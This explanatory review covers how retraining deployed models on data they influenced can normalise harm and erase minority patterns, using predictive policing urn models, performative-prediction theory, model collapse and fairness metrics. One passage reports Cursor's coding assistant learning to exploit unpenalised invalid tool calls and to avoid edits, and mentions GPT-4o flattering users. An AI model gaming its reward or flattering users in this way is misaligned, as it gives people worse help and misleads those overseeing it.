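# Retraining deployed models on data they have influenced: how harmful behaviour becomes normal and minority patterns disappear

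## How a deployed model comes to be retrained on data it has shaped

A machine learning model is a program that takes its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. As prices, slang and products change, those examples become outdated and the model makes more mistakes, so its operators collect newer examples and train it again. But many models have already influenced the newer examples they are trained on. A recommender system determines which videos people see, and so which ones they can click on. A credit model determines who gets a loan, and so whose repayments the bank can observe. A chatbot's sentences end up on web pages that developers gather to train the next chatbot.

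Data of this kind are *model-influenced*, meaning that their content, labels or selection depend on what an earlier model did. The *retraining loop* is the cycle in which a model is deployed, influences new data and is then retrained on those data. A *generation* is either one round of the loop or the model that round produces. The loop can do harm in two ways. A harmful output may enter the data and be treated as correct, or a way of speaking or behaving that few people share may disappear from the data.

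### Two rounds with two videos

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) illustrates the loop with a video platform. The platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. Suppose that the average visitor would watch each of two videos, A and B, for 4 minutes on its merits, and that prominence adds half a minute of viewing for every minute the model predicts. The first model has little data and wrongly predicts 10 minutes for A and 6 for B.

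Visitors then watch A for 9 minutes (4 + 5) and B for 7 (4 + 3). The platform retrains on these records, and the second model predicts 9 and 7. In the next round visitors watch for 8.5 and 7.5 minutes, which become the third model's predictions. The logs accurately show that people watched A for longer, but a model's prediction contributed to that difference. In this case the original error shrinks, with the gap between the predictions falling from 4 minutes to 1, but both predictions approach 8 minutes, twice as long as visitors would watch either video without the added prominence. If prominence instead added 1.2 minutes per predicted minute, the gap would widen to 4.8 minutes and then to about 5.8.

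### What automation adds

A team can retrain a model by hand, with someone looking through the new data first. In an automated loop, software starts the retraining and adds the new data with little or no human review. Teams often retrain on a fixed schedule, or when a measure of drift (change in the incoming data) crosses a threshold, according to *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026). Engineers interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) appear to retrain at arbitrary intervals, without knowing how the interval affects prediction quality.

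Monitoring software can also trigger incremental retraining, which updates the existing model with new data instead of rebuilding it from scratch. The European training text *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* notes that a full rebuild may avoid biases that incremental updates accumulate. It also stresses version control, so that a team can trace what changed and restore an earlier version.

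Some retraining loops are very short. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains its code-completion model Tab in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours, according to Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026). *Position* argues that many deployed systems should never stop learning, because the world outgrows any fixed model. It cites Tab's results as evidence: the model came to show 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. That is a real gain, but acceptance is also the sort of signal such systems learn from, and it can't be used on its own to detect needs that users have stopped bringing to the tool.

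Systems differ widely in how much human review they keep. In *A Case-Driven Multi-Agent Framework for E-Commerce Search Relevance* (2026), ByteDance's Global E-Commerce Search Relevance Team describes a nearly closed loop in which AI agents label samples of live search traffic every day, scheduled jobs train a new model, and automatic circuit breakers can stop a bad version from going live. Engineers keep more control in *AutoLR* (2026), a system for industrial recommenders. The software proposes, builds, trains and tests changes to the model, but engineers decide which changes go to live tests and which reach all users. They mainly review the finished model, so they may approve a good test result without having seen the individual records behind it.

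### Routes from a model to its next training set

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) breaks an automated decision into steps. A person with certain traits arrives from some population, and the system records some of those traits as features. A model turns the features into a prediction, which leads to a decision. Later an outcome appears, and the record may be added to the training data. The decision can affect any of these steps except the prediction, which gives five feedback loops, and several can run at once.

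| Loop | What the decision alters | Example | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them | Representation |
| Individual | A person's actual traits | Recommended news shifts a reader's opinion | Historical |
| Feature | The recorded traits | A repaid loan raises a credit score | Measurement |
| Outcome | The result itself | A higher interest rate makes default more likely | Measurement |
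| ML model | Which results enter the training data | A lender sees repayments only from people it lent to | Representation |

Representation bias means the data do not mirror the population. Historical bias means the data mirror the population accurately, but earlier unfair treatment shaped that population. Measurement bias means the recorded quantity is a worse proxy for the intended one in some groups than in others. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a documented health care case in which an algorithm used past costs as a proxy for medical need and so favoured white patients over Black ones. This kind of error can arise without a feedback loop, but retraining can carry it forward.

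Selection, the "ML model" loop in the table, requires no change in anyone's behaviour. A bank finds out that it wrongly approved an applicant when the loan goes bad, but it never finds out that it wrongly refused one, so it can use its data to correct only the first kind of mistake. Predictive policing has the same structure, since police record crime where they patrol. Pagan and colleagues simulated selection on a platform that learns about users' interest in an item only when it recommends that item. Predictions soon became accurate for the more interested of two groups but stayed poor for the other much longer. Predictions for the second group eventually recovered only because noise in the data occasionally pushed one of its members over the threshold for a recommendation.

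Departure is harder to reverse. In another of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, a platform began with 496 users from one group and 504 from a second, less interested group. Any user who received no recommendation left the platform, and each replacement came from either group with a probability equal to that group's current share. After 10,000 steps the second group had 89 members, and it stayed near that level. Removing users after one missed recommendation is a severe rule, so the figure of 89 should not be read as a forecast. But the simulation shows that a group can start with half the users and still dwindle.

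The individual, feature and outcome loops all change the people or what the system records about them. *Performativity* usually means the effect of a model's predictions on the outcomes it is trained to predict, but *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a synthesis of 84 works, uses the term for any influence of a model on its future data. The paper contrasts a hospital model whose predictions can be self-defeating with one whose predictions can be self-fulfilling. The first estimates the chance that a patient will soon return after discharge. A high estimate prompts follow-up care, which keeps the patient well, and a model retrained on that good result may then underestimate the risk for patients who get no follow-up. The second estimates the chance of death, and a high estimate can lead clinicians to withhold life-saving treatment, so that the patient dies as predicted.

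People also adapt to the model on purpose. An applicant who opens several credit lines to look more creditworthy changes the features the model uses without becoming more able to repay. Pagan and colleagues call such feedback loops adversarial.

Their classification comes from decision systems, where a model sorts people or items. Systems that write, label and converse can influence retraining data in other ways. A model's predictions can directly become training labels. In the framework of *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024), each classifier trains on labels that its predecessor assigned. ByteDance's daily loop is a similar commercial system, but a separate AI annotator assigns the labels, using web searches and written standards.

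Models influence later training data most widely through the text they generate. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by August 2026 about 24% of crawlable web pages contained text that a language model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The estimate is based on a sample of 5.1 million pages and corrects for the errors of AI-text detectors. The share is 27.5% among the least connected sites, which include small businesses, local organisations and personal pages, and 11.6% among the most connected. The growth is therefore strongest in the part of the web where one might look for local and unusual writing, although English pages contain more of this text than pages in other languages. Developers filter what they collect, and a share of pages is not a share of training text, but generated text can clearly enter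 training data. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) recounts that Google researchers had already begun to watermark their translation system's output because they worried that the system would learn from its own translations.

Finally, developers train the next version of a model towards answers that users rated highly or responded to well. The best-known chatbot case is OpenAI's 2025 update of GPT-4o, which flattered its users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' responses to its coding assistant, Composer, into a reward signal and can ship a new version every five hours. The team at first discarded examples in which the assistant issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Invalid commands on hard tasks therefore carried no penalty, and the model learned to issue them. Later the model began to ask clarifying questions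 instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it did not write. Engineers noticed the fall in edits through monitoring and changed the reward.

### Normalisation, erasure and mere persistence

*Normalisation of harm* is the process by which a harmful output enters the training data and counts as correct or preferred. In the case of the hospital death, if the patient would have survived with treatment, the prediction was wrong when the model made it. But the record shows a forecast of death followed by a death, so retraining on it strengthens the same forecast for similar patients.

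*Erasure* is the loss of a minority pattern from the training data, or from what the model can recognise or produce. Minority patterns are forms of language, behaviour or need that are rare in the data because few people share them. In one experiment by Wyllie and colleagues, image generators were trained on their predecessors' pictures, and the minority group's share of the output fell to 0%. Erasure is part of a wider degradation that researchers call model collapse.

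Feedback can make a bias grow, make it persist, or make a rare pattern vanish, and discussions often conflate these three outcomes. In the example of the two videos, the bias grows when each predicted minute adds 1.2 minutes of viewing, because the unfounded gap between the videos widens every round. *Data Feedback Loops* shows that bias tends to stay stable when a model's outputs are about as biased as the data it learned from. A stable bias is still harmful, because the same people keep receiving worse treatment and each generation brings new data that appear to justify it.

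A third video, in a language that few visitors speak, illustrates erasure. The first model rates it so low that the platform never shows it. It collects no watch time, so the next training set contains nothing about it. Hardt's analysis excludes this case by assuming that every kind of item in circulation before deployment stays in circulation afterwards.

If the last speakers of an accent abandon a voice assistant, the average error among its remaining users may well fall, so measuring only that error can miss the loss of those speakers. Not every feedback loop does damage. When Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform that began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, accurate new observations gradually removed the error.

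### Three measures of a gap between groups

Suppose that a bank's model judges 100 applicants from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60, of whom the model approves 54 (90%) | 40, of whom the model approves 28 (70%) |
| Would default | 40, of whom the model approves 8 (20%) | 60, of whom the model approves 6 (10%) |
| All applicants | 62 approvals (62%) | 34 approvals (34%) |

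The *equal-opportunity gap* is the difference between groups in the share of actual positive cases that the model identifies as positive. Here the positive cases are people who would repay, and the gap is 90 − 70 = 20 percentage points. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) compute the gap between men and women in each of 28 professions and average the squared gaps, so that gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. In their experiments, this average grew before the usual measures of language quality showed serious damage.

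*Demographic parity* holds when the model approves the same share of each group, regardless of who would repay. The bank's approval rates differ by 62 − 34 = 28 points. *Equalised odds* holds when the model approves the same share of each group among people who would repay, and also among people who would default. Wyllie and colleagues report the larger of these two differences between groups, which here is 20 points (the other is 10).

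The measures can give different results. If the bank treated group B as it treats group A, it would approve 36 of the 40 who would repay and 12 of the 60 who would default. The equal-opportunity gap and the equalised-odds difference would fall to zero, but the approval rates would still be 62% and 48%, because fewer people in group B would repay. Whether the bank should accept that difference depends partly on why fewer would repay. Earlier refusals and higher interest rates may be among the reasons.

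### Why the risk is normative

Retraining turns what is common into what counts as proper. A language model learns to give high probability to whatever is frequent in its training text, so a newer model is likely to produce the phrases that earlier models overused. Visokay and colleagues conclude from their figures that earlier language models increasingly shape the conventions and norms of later ones.

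The old model can also shape the data used to test its replacement. Suppose the bank keeps no repayment records and uses the old model's approvals as its list of good customers, both to train the next model and to grade it. Group B now has 34 good customers in the data, and the 12 people whom the old model refused but who would have repaid count as correct refusals. A new model that copies the old one exactly earns a perfect score, with an equal-opportunity gap of zero and an equalised-odds difference of zero. Only demographic parity, which needs no labels, still shows a 28-point difference. To detect the mistaken refusals, the bank would need data collected without the model's influence, such as repayment records from a few applicants approved at random.

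In experiments by Wyllie and colleagues, later classifiers appeared almost 100% accurate and showed no equalised-odds difference when graded against their predecessors' labels. But classifiers on two digit-recognition tasks had lost 10 to 15% of their accuracy over 40 generations when graded against the original data.

At ByteDance, the influence extends to the written relevance standards. The team defines an error as a disagreement between the live model and a reference label under the current standards. One AI agent plays a shopper, another applies the standards, and the two discuss doubtful search results for up to five rounds. When they agree on a verdict that the standards cannot justify, the system flags the standards for revision.

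## What the mathematics of repeated retraining predicts

Mathematical models simplify the retraining loop to a few of its rules so that researchers can work out the consequences. The models show that these few rules can be enough to make an error permanent or remove a rare pattern, but not how often real systems follow them. The simplest of these models concerns selection in predictive policing.

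### Patrols drawn from an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police precinct with one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Each day the precinct draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area and returns the ball to the urn. If the officer finds a crime there, the precinct adds another ball of the same colour. It adds nothing for the area the officer didn't visit. The goal is to patrol in proportion to crime, so that an area with 30% of the crime gets 30% of the patrols.

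Suppose first that the two areas have the same crime rate. Each should get half of the patrols, but the share of red balls instead settles at a random value, and the odds of each value depend only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. With one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Starting with more balls narrows the range of likely shares, but centres it on the starting share rather than on half. In one simulation, Ensign and colleagues start with 609 and 379 balls, the incident counts for the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents. If those two areas had identical crime rates, the first would still get about 62% of the patrols indefinitely, give or take a couple of points, because it had 62% of the recorded incidents at the start.

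If the crime rates differ even slightly, the imbalance grows. Ensign and colleagues prove that if a visit to A turns up a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time, the urn ends up sending every patrol to B. The correct split would send 47.6% of patrols to A (10/21). But even starting from that split, only 45.2% of new balls are red, because the officer goes to B more often and also finds more crime per visit there. The share of red balls therefore keeps falling.

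The share of red balls can fall very slowly, though. On average the number of red balls grows as the number of black balls to the power 10/11, so an urn that starts with 100 of each needs more than 200,000 black balls before black outnumbers red by two to one. The share falls faster when the two rates differ more or when old data is discarded sooner. In the Oakland simulation the estimated rates were 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and each ball had a 1% chance of vanishing every day, which imitates a system trained only on recent records. Over 1,000 simulated days the urn converged on sending all patrols to the first area, although its share of the incidents was only 56.7%.

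Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues add these reports to the urn and calculate where the patrol shares now settle. If reports and patrol finds carry equal weight and both reflect the true crime rates, A gets 46.4% of patrols when the rates are 10% and 11%, which is close to correct, but 17.7% instead of 25% when the rates are 10% and 30%. Reports therefore stop the runaway feedback but don't remove the bias. Ensign and colleagues point out that the bias is negligible only when the areas have similar crime rates or the precinct largely ignores what its patrols find, and a precinct with similar rates everywhere has little use for predictions.

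Their correction adds a second draw. When the officer finds a crime, the precinct draws another ball and records the crime only if the two colours differ. Suppose 90% of the balls are red, for area A, and the rest are black, for area B. A crime found in A then enters the record 10% of the time, and a crime found in B enters it 90% of the time. The chance that a given day adds a red ball is 0.9 × 0.1 × A's crime rate, and the chance that it adds a black ball is 0.1 × 0.9 × B's crime rate. Both crime rates are multiplied by 0.09, so new balls arrive in proportion to crime. Resident reports don't depend on patrols, so the precinct uses the second draw only for crimes that officers find.

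Because the filter works on the incoming records, a police force could apply it without access to the vendor's software. Ensign and colleagues tested this with PredPol, a commercial prediction system, again in simulation. Without the filter, PredPol's forecasts varied wildly between runs and did not converge to the true proportions. Adding it made the forecasts fluctuate around the correct values, though they were still noisy.

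The correction discards more data as patrols become more uneven. With equal crime rates and a 90 to 10 split of patrols, the precinct discards 82% of the crimes its officers find, and with a 99 to 1 split it discards 98%. If no officer ever visits B, the precinct has no discovered crimes from B to use in the correction. The method also assumes that officers and residents record crime at its true rate in both areas. Ensign and colleagues warn that their solution might fail otherwise, and they acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reporting is noisy and skewed by area.

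### When retraining settles

In the urn model, crime does not respond to patrols. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave performativity, where outcomes do respond to predictions, its standard mathematical form. In this framework, each deployed model produces its own distribution of data. Retraining means finding the model with the lowest average error on the data that the current model produced, deploying it, and repeating. A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest average error on the data it produces, so retraining returns the same model.

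Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three numbers. ε measures how far the data shift when the model's parameters change by one unit, γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around its minimum, and L measures how much a shift in the data can change the slope of the error curve. Perdomo and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εL/γ. If ε is smaller than γ/L, this factor is below 1 and retraining converges from any starting point. With a factor of 0.6, for instance, ten rounds leave less than 1% of the original distance.

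For a single number predicted with squared error, L and γ are equal, so the condition requires the outcome to move by less than one unit for each unit change in the prediction. This is why the gap between the two videos closed when each predicted minute added half a minute of viewing, and widened when it added 1.2 minutes.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that each condition is necessary, by constructing cases where retraining fails without it. In the simplest case, people respond abruptly to a change in the prediction. Suppose drivers avoid a road if the forecast puts the probability of a traffic jam at one half or higher, so a jam forms only if the forecast is lower. If a model predicts 0, a jam forms, so the retrained model predicts 1. That prevents the jam, and the next model predicts 0 again. The predictions alternate forever, and no stable model exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms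 in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such abrupt responses are common in practice because decision-makers often act on whether a score passes a threshold.

Finite data weaken the guarantee further. Perdomo and colleagues' finite-sample version of the theorem applies only when ε is below half of γ/L, and it guarantees only that the model ends up near the stable one. The number of records needed per round grows exponentially with the number of features in each record.

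A stable model also need not be a good one. It has the lowest error on the data it produces, but a different model might produce data that are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between the stable model and the best one by a multiple of ε, so the two are close when feedback is weak. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which the only stable model has the highest error of any model once deployed. Retraining there converges to this worst model whenever ε lies between γ/(2L) and γ/L, which is inside the range where Perdomo and colleagues guarantee convergence. Successive models would agree more and more closely as they approached it, which an engineer could mistake for a sign of health.

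The convergence theorem also assumes that the operator observes everyone's outcome, but a lender sees outcomes only for the applicants it accepts. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that retraining on accepted cases alone can produce a model as far from the right one as the set of allowed models permits. This can happen in a single round, and even if nobody reacts to the model.

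Their proof uses a small example that can be read as a loan decision. Every applicant would repay. Nine in ten have a feature with the value −1, and one in ten has the value +1. The model multiplies the feature by a weight that can't be negative, and the lender accepts anyone whose result is at least zero. With any positive weight, only the +1 applicants get loans. All of them repay, so retraining on their records pushes the weight to its maximum. If the lender had everyone's records, the best available weight would be zero, and everyone would get a loan. Instead, refusing 90% of applicants becomes standard, and the lender never gets records showing that they would have repaid.

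Valdrighi and colleagues propose a more cautious form of retraining. For each refused applicant, the lender sets a lower and an upper limit on the chance of repayment, and the new model minimises the worst error that these limits allow. This limits how far the new model can be from the one that full records would produce. In their lending simulations, the method closely matched retraining with complete records. The bound is tighter when the limits are closer together, but a lender who knows nothing about the people it refuses can only set them at 0 and 100%, which is always valid but not very informative.

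### Strong feedback and the stable signal

On a large platform, the model's influence may outweigh everything else that determines what people click on. Hardt shows that retraining can still converge there, given a suitable penalty on large predictions. Suppose the average outcome for an item is s + βf, where f is the deployed prediction. The *stable signal* s is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the deployed model, and the *feedback strength* β is how much the outcome changes when the prediction changes by one unit. In the example of the two videos, s was 4 minutes.

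The next model minimises its squared error plus δ times the square of its own prediction. This extra term is a regularisation penalty, which pulls predictions towards zero. Engineers usually add one so that a model does not fit noise in its training data. For a candidate prediction a and an outcome y, the quantity to minimise is the average of (a − y)² + δa². Setting half of its derivative to zero gives a − (s + βf) + δa = 0. Solving for a gives the prediction of the next generation:

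f(t+1) = (s + βf(t)) / (1 + δ)

A prediction that retraining leaves unchanged must satisfy (1 + δ)f = s + βf, so it equals s/(1 + δ − β). Subtracting this value from both sides of the update shows that each round multiplies the prediction's distance from it by β/(1 + δ). Retraining therefore converges when |β| is below 1 + δ. With no penalty (δ = 0), this again requires the outcome to move by less than one unit per unit of prediction. Engineers choose δ, so they can make retraining converge under positive feedback of any strength by setting δ above β − 1.

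If each predicted minute adds 1.2 minutes of viewing in the two-video example and the penalty is δ = 1, the predictions go from 10 and 6 minutes to 8 and 5.6, then to 6.8 and 5.36, and both approach 5. The model ends up rating the two equally good videos equally. But it does not predict viewing time correctly, because visitors watch for 4 + 1.2 × 5 = 10 minutes when the prediction is 5. Hardt therefore claims that the ranking of the alternatives survives, but not the absolute numbers.

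If only the ranking matters, the platform can instead rescale all predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that the ranking then approaches that of the stable signal, however strong the positive feedback is, as long as it is the same for every item. In his example, a click is 90% the result of display ranking and 10% the result of item quality, and retraining eventually settles on quality. Each round leaves up to 90% of the remaining distortion in place, so removing nine-tenths of the original distortion can take 22 rounds.

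The calculation treats each item separately, so it still holds if the model changes how often each item appears. Hardt also extends it to feedback that varies over time and to some nonlinear responses, and shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to estimate β. The result therefore covers much more than weak feedback. But the reassuring conclusion that good items end up above bad ones depends on a condition that a platform can't take for granted.

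### Equal merit and unequal feedback

Suppose that a music service hosts two groups of musicians whose songs would attract the same amount of listening on their merits, with s = 1 for both. Listeners to group B's genre rely heavily on recommendations, and listeners to group A's genre mostly search for what they want. The feedback strength is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. Hardt's formula gives the predictions on which retraining settles:

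| Penalty δ | Group A (β = 0.2) | Group B (β = 0.8) | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 5 | 4 times |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 1.5 times |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.07 times |

Without a penalty, the predicted listening for B's songs is four times that for A's, and this gap comes entirely from the recommendations. The predictions are correct. At a prediction of 5, B's songs get 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5 units of listening. A test that compares predictions with outcomes would find no error in either group.

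Unequal feedback can reverse the ranking. If A's songs were better, with s = 1.2, the model would still rank them below B's, both without a penalty (1.5 against 5) and with δ = 1 (0.67 against 0.83). A's songs would rank higher only if δ exceeded 2.8. A penalty that large would also push every prediction far below actual listening, so the service would need a reason other than accuracy to choose it.

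Convergence therefore does not imply equal treatment. Equal feedback wouldn't guarantee fairness either, because the stable signal, s, can contain historical bias. If lenders refused loans to a district for decades, its residents may default more often, regardless of what today's model predicts. That difference is part of s, so a model that converges on it meets Hardt's criterion for success and will keep reproducing the effects of the old refusals with little error.

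### How finite samples lose rare patterns

Hardt's results describe averages over unlimited data. Real training sets are finite, so a rare pattern may be missing from one. Suppose a language model generates the entire training set for its successor, and a dialect expression appears in 0.1% of the items it writes. The chance that 1,000 items contain no instance of the expression is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. If that happens, a successor that copies the frequencies in its training data will give the expression a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it unless someone adds it back from another source.

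The probability that a random sample misses a pattern depends on how many examples of it the sample is expected to contain. When that number is one, the probability is about 37%, even for a pattern that makes up one billionth of the data in a sample of a billion items.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call the loss of rare content *early model collapse*. In *late model collapse*, the model's output barely resembles the original data and is often much less varied. They regard finite sampling as the primary cause, but models also introduce errors. A model may be too simple to represent the data, as when a single bell curve has to fit data with two peaks, or its training procedure may favour some solutions over others.

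They show that if sampling error is the only source of change and each generation trains only on data from the previous one, the process always ends with a single pattern remaining. The chance that a given pattern is the survivor equals its original share. The dialect expression starts at 0.1%, so it has a 99.9% chance of eventually disappearing and a 0.1% chance of replacing everything else. Its *expected* share stays at exactly 0.1% throughout, so an average over many parallel runs would show no change even if nearly every run lost the expression.

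How long this takes is a separate matter, and here the mathematics is kinder to common patterns than to rare ones. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, find that the time until a model forgets a word is roughly proportional to the number of times the word occurred in the original data. Their formula for one simple process, in which word counts follow a Poisson distribution, gives these chances that a word has vanished:

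| Occurrences in the original data | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | less than 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 14% |

Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting takes a long time, at least in these simple settings. That is right for frequent words, but the same table shows that a word with a single occurrence is more likely than not to be gone after two rounds. This is a concern for speakers of small dialects. Shumailov and colleagues connect the loss of rare events to fairness, noting that low-probability events are often relevant to marginalised groups. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) develop the argument for languages and communities with little data in *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*. They expect models to become narrow rather than incoherent, remaining good at frequent patterns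 but increasingly unable to handle the rest.

*Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) raises a serious objection to this line of work, arguing that much of the alarm rests on unrealistic conditions. One such condition is training every generation only on its predecessor's output, since developers don't normally throw away their real data. Whether a model has collapsed also depends on the definition, and the paper counts eight in the literature, some of which conflict. According to the list in *Context Collapse* (2026), one definition requires a rapid and critical fall in performance, while another requires only that rare data become under-represented. The second is the relevant one for minority patterns, because a model could lose an expression with a share of 0.1% while its average performance barely changed.

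### When badly served users leave

Sampling can remove a pattern from the data while the people who use it remain, but those people may also leave. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models a service whose users are more likely to quit the more errors they experience, while a fixed number of new users arrive each round. Suppose that in each round the chance of quitting equals the error rate and each group gains 1,000 new users. A group with a 20% error rate then settles at 5,000 users, and one with a 50% error rate settles at 2,000. The next model minimises average error over the remaining users, so it suits the larger group better, and more of the smaller group leave.

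Hashimoto and colleagues show that a service which starts out fair may not stay fair. In one of their examples, members of one group want the value −1, members of the other want +1, and the model must give everyone the same number. When the groups are the same size, it chooses 0, which serves both equally. If the +1 group reaches 51% by chance, the best compromise moves to 0.02, so the squared error falls to 0.96 for the larger group and rises to 1.04 for the smaller. Under the example's rule for who stays, the service keeps 38% of the larger group and 35% of the smaller. Once new users join, the larger group's lead has grown by about a tenth, and it keeps growing. Apart from the even split, the only points where the model stops changing are those where it serves one group and ignores the other.

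Repeated retraining amplifies a small imbalance between two groups whenever improving the service for one harms the other enough, relative to how readily users leave. This can happen even when a single model could serve everyone well. In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, one classification rule was accurate for two equally large groups, and the first models learned it. Random fluctuations then gave one group slightly fewer records. After 500 rounds, that group had almost disappeared from the data, and the model served it badly.

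The proposed remedy is to minimise the highest average error among all possible subgroups above a chosen size, instead of the average error over everyone. In practice, this means ignoring examples with errors below a cut-off during training and giving extra weight to those with errors above it. The operator does not need to know who belongs to which group, which is useful for services that don't collect this information. In the simulation, this kept accuracy at about 80% for both groups.

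Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method on text autocompletion, using tweets in African-American English and in standard American English. Crowd workers retyped tweets with the help of different models, rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using the system. When the researchers put these answers into their equations, the new training method raised median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70% to 85%, while results for standard English got slightly worse. The researchers assigned each worker a dialect and simulated the later rounds, so the test doesn't show that actual speakers would have kept using the system.

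The method uses only errors to identify who is badly served, so it can't distinguish a minority from noisy records or malicious inputs, which also produce large errors. This problem is relevant to any attempt to protect rare patterns automatically, and Hashimoto and colleagues leave it open. They also consider the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, where the groups it protects may not be the ones that have suffered discrimination.

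### What fresh data restore

*Fresh data* are data collected without influence from the model being retrained. In Hardt's analysis of language models, they serve as the stable signal. Suppose a share λ of each new training set comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh. With unlimited data, the next model reproduces this mixture exactly, so each round multiplies the error by λ, and after t rounds the error is λ^t times its initial value. Even a 10% share of fresh data therefore eventually brings the model back to the true distribution. This still works if the fresh share shrinks slowly, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but not if it halves every round.

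Developers often keep their old data, however, and add to them. Every round then leaves the earlier errors in the pool, and a new batch of fresh data is a smaller and smaller part of the total. Hardt shows that the error in this case shrinks only as t to the power −r/(r+g), where r is the amount of fresh data and g the amount of generated data that each round adds. If the initial pool is as large as each later addition, the number of rounds needed to cut the error to a tenth is as follows:

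| Fresh share of new data | Only the latest data | All data kept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | about 130 |
| 10% | 22 | about 15 billion |

For practical purposes, a model in the bottom right-hand cell never recovers from its initial error.

Hardt's result seems to contradict the usual advice to keep old data, but the two address different problems. Hardt studies how soon a model that is already wrong improves, while the research behind the usual advice examines whether repeated sampling degrades data that were sound to begin with. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) finds that collapse no longer occurs if generated data accumulate alongside the original real data instead of replacing them. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) summarises the theory as showing that full replacement inevitably destroys variety, while accumulation can keep training stable in the long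 run. However, keeping all the data preserves old mistakes as well as rare examples. To prevent erasure and also undo normalised harm, a developer would have to keep the original human data and be much more selective about the generated data.

Fresh data cost money, and generated data may increase the amount a developer needs. Jarvis and colleagues work through a simplified theoretical model in which cutting the test error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes ten times as much data if all of it is real, but a hundred times as much if 10% is synthetic. They accept that the model may be pessimistic. If it is roughly right, the burden falls hardest on communities that have little text and can't easily pay for more.

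Hardt's formulas for fresh data also assume that the data is unlimited and, like his analysis of the videos, that every relevant context remains represented. Neither assumption holds for these communities. Because of the first assumption, Hardt's model never changes when no fresh data is added, whereas with finite samples the same process ends with a single surviving pattern.

If each training set consists of 900 generated items and 100 fresh ones, Hardt's formula predicts that the model will converge on the correct share for the dialect expression, which is 0.1%. But 100 fresh items have less than a 10% chance of including the expression. If each model copies the frequencies in its training data, in the long run about two-thirds of the training sets will not contain the expression, and the models trained on them will be unable to produce it. A developer who collects text at random would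 need about 3,000 fresh items in every round to have a 95% chance of including it at least once, but would need far fewer by asking people who speak the dialect.

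## Experiments that retrain models on their own output

Most of the formulas above assume that each model copies its training data exactly, apart from random sampling error. Neural networks introduce other errors that are hard to predict from theory, so researchers study them by experiment. They train a model, collect its output, train the next model on that output and repeat, up to 40 times. They can change one condition at a time and compare every generation with the original data. However, these experiments have no real users, so they don't show the effects of people quitting a service or adapting to a model unless the researchers simulate that behaviour.

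### Labels inherited from the previous model

Wyllie and colleagues ran the most extensive of the early experiments, using four image datasets. Two contain digits: one has handwritten digits, and the other has digits photographed on houses. The researchers coloured the digits red or green to create two artificial groups, and the classifiers had to separate digits below 5 from the rest. The third dataset, CelebA, contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Classifiers predict whether a face is labelled "attractive", and the groups are men and women. The fourth, FairFace, contains about 108,000 faces, roughly balanced by gender and across seven racial categories. Classifiers predict gender, and the groups are defined by race and age.

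In the first setup, only labels pass from one generation to the next. A single image generator, trained on the original set, supplies the pictures for every generation. A classifier trained on the original labels labels these pictures for the first model in the chain, and each later model trains on labels from the model before it. The digit chains ran for 40 generations. The face chains took about a week to train, and the researchers stopped them after 5 to 10 generations.

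On FairFace, where the classifier chooses between two genders, accuracy fell from 57% to chance, about 50%, within 10 generations. A classifier trained on the real photographs reached 88%, so retraining accounted for only about 7 points of the loss. Most of the damage came from switching from real pictures to generated ones, before any model had learned from another model's predictions. On CelebA the classifiers were close to chance from the start, because the generator produced far too many faces that counted as unattractive. The digit tasks began with good classifiers, so their loss of 10 to 15% over 40 generations is better evidence of slow decline.

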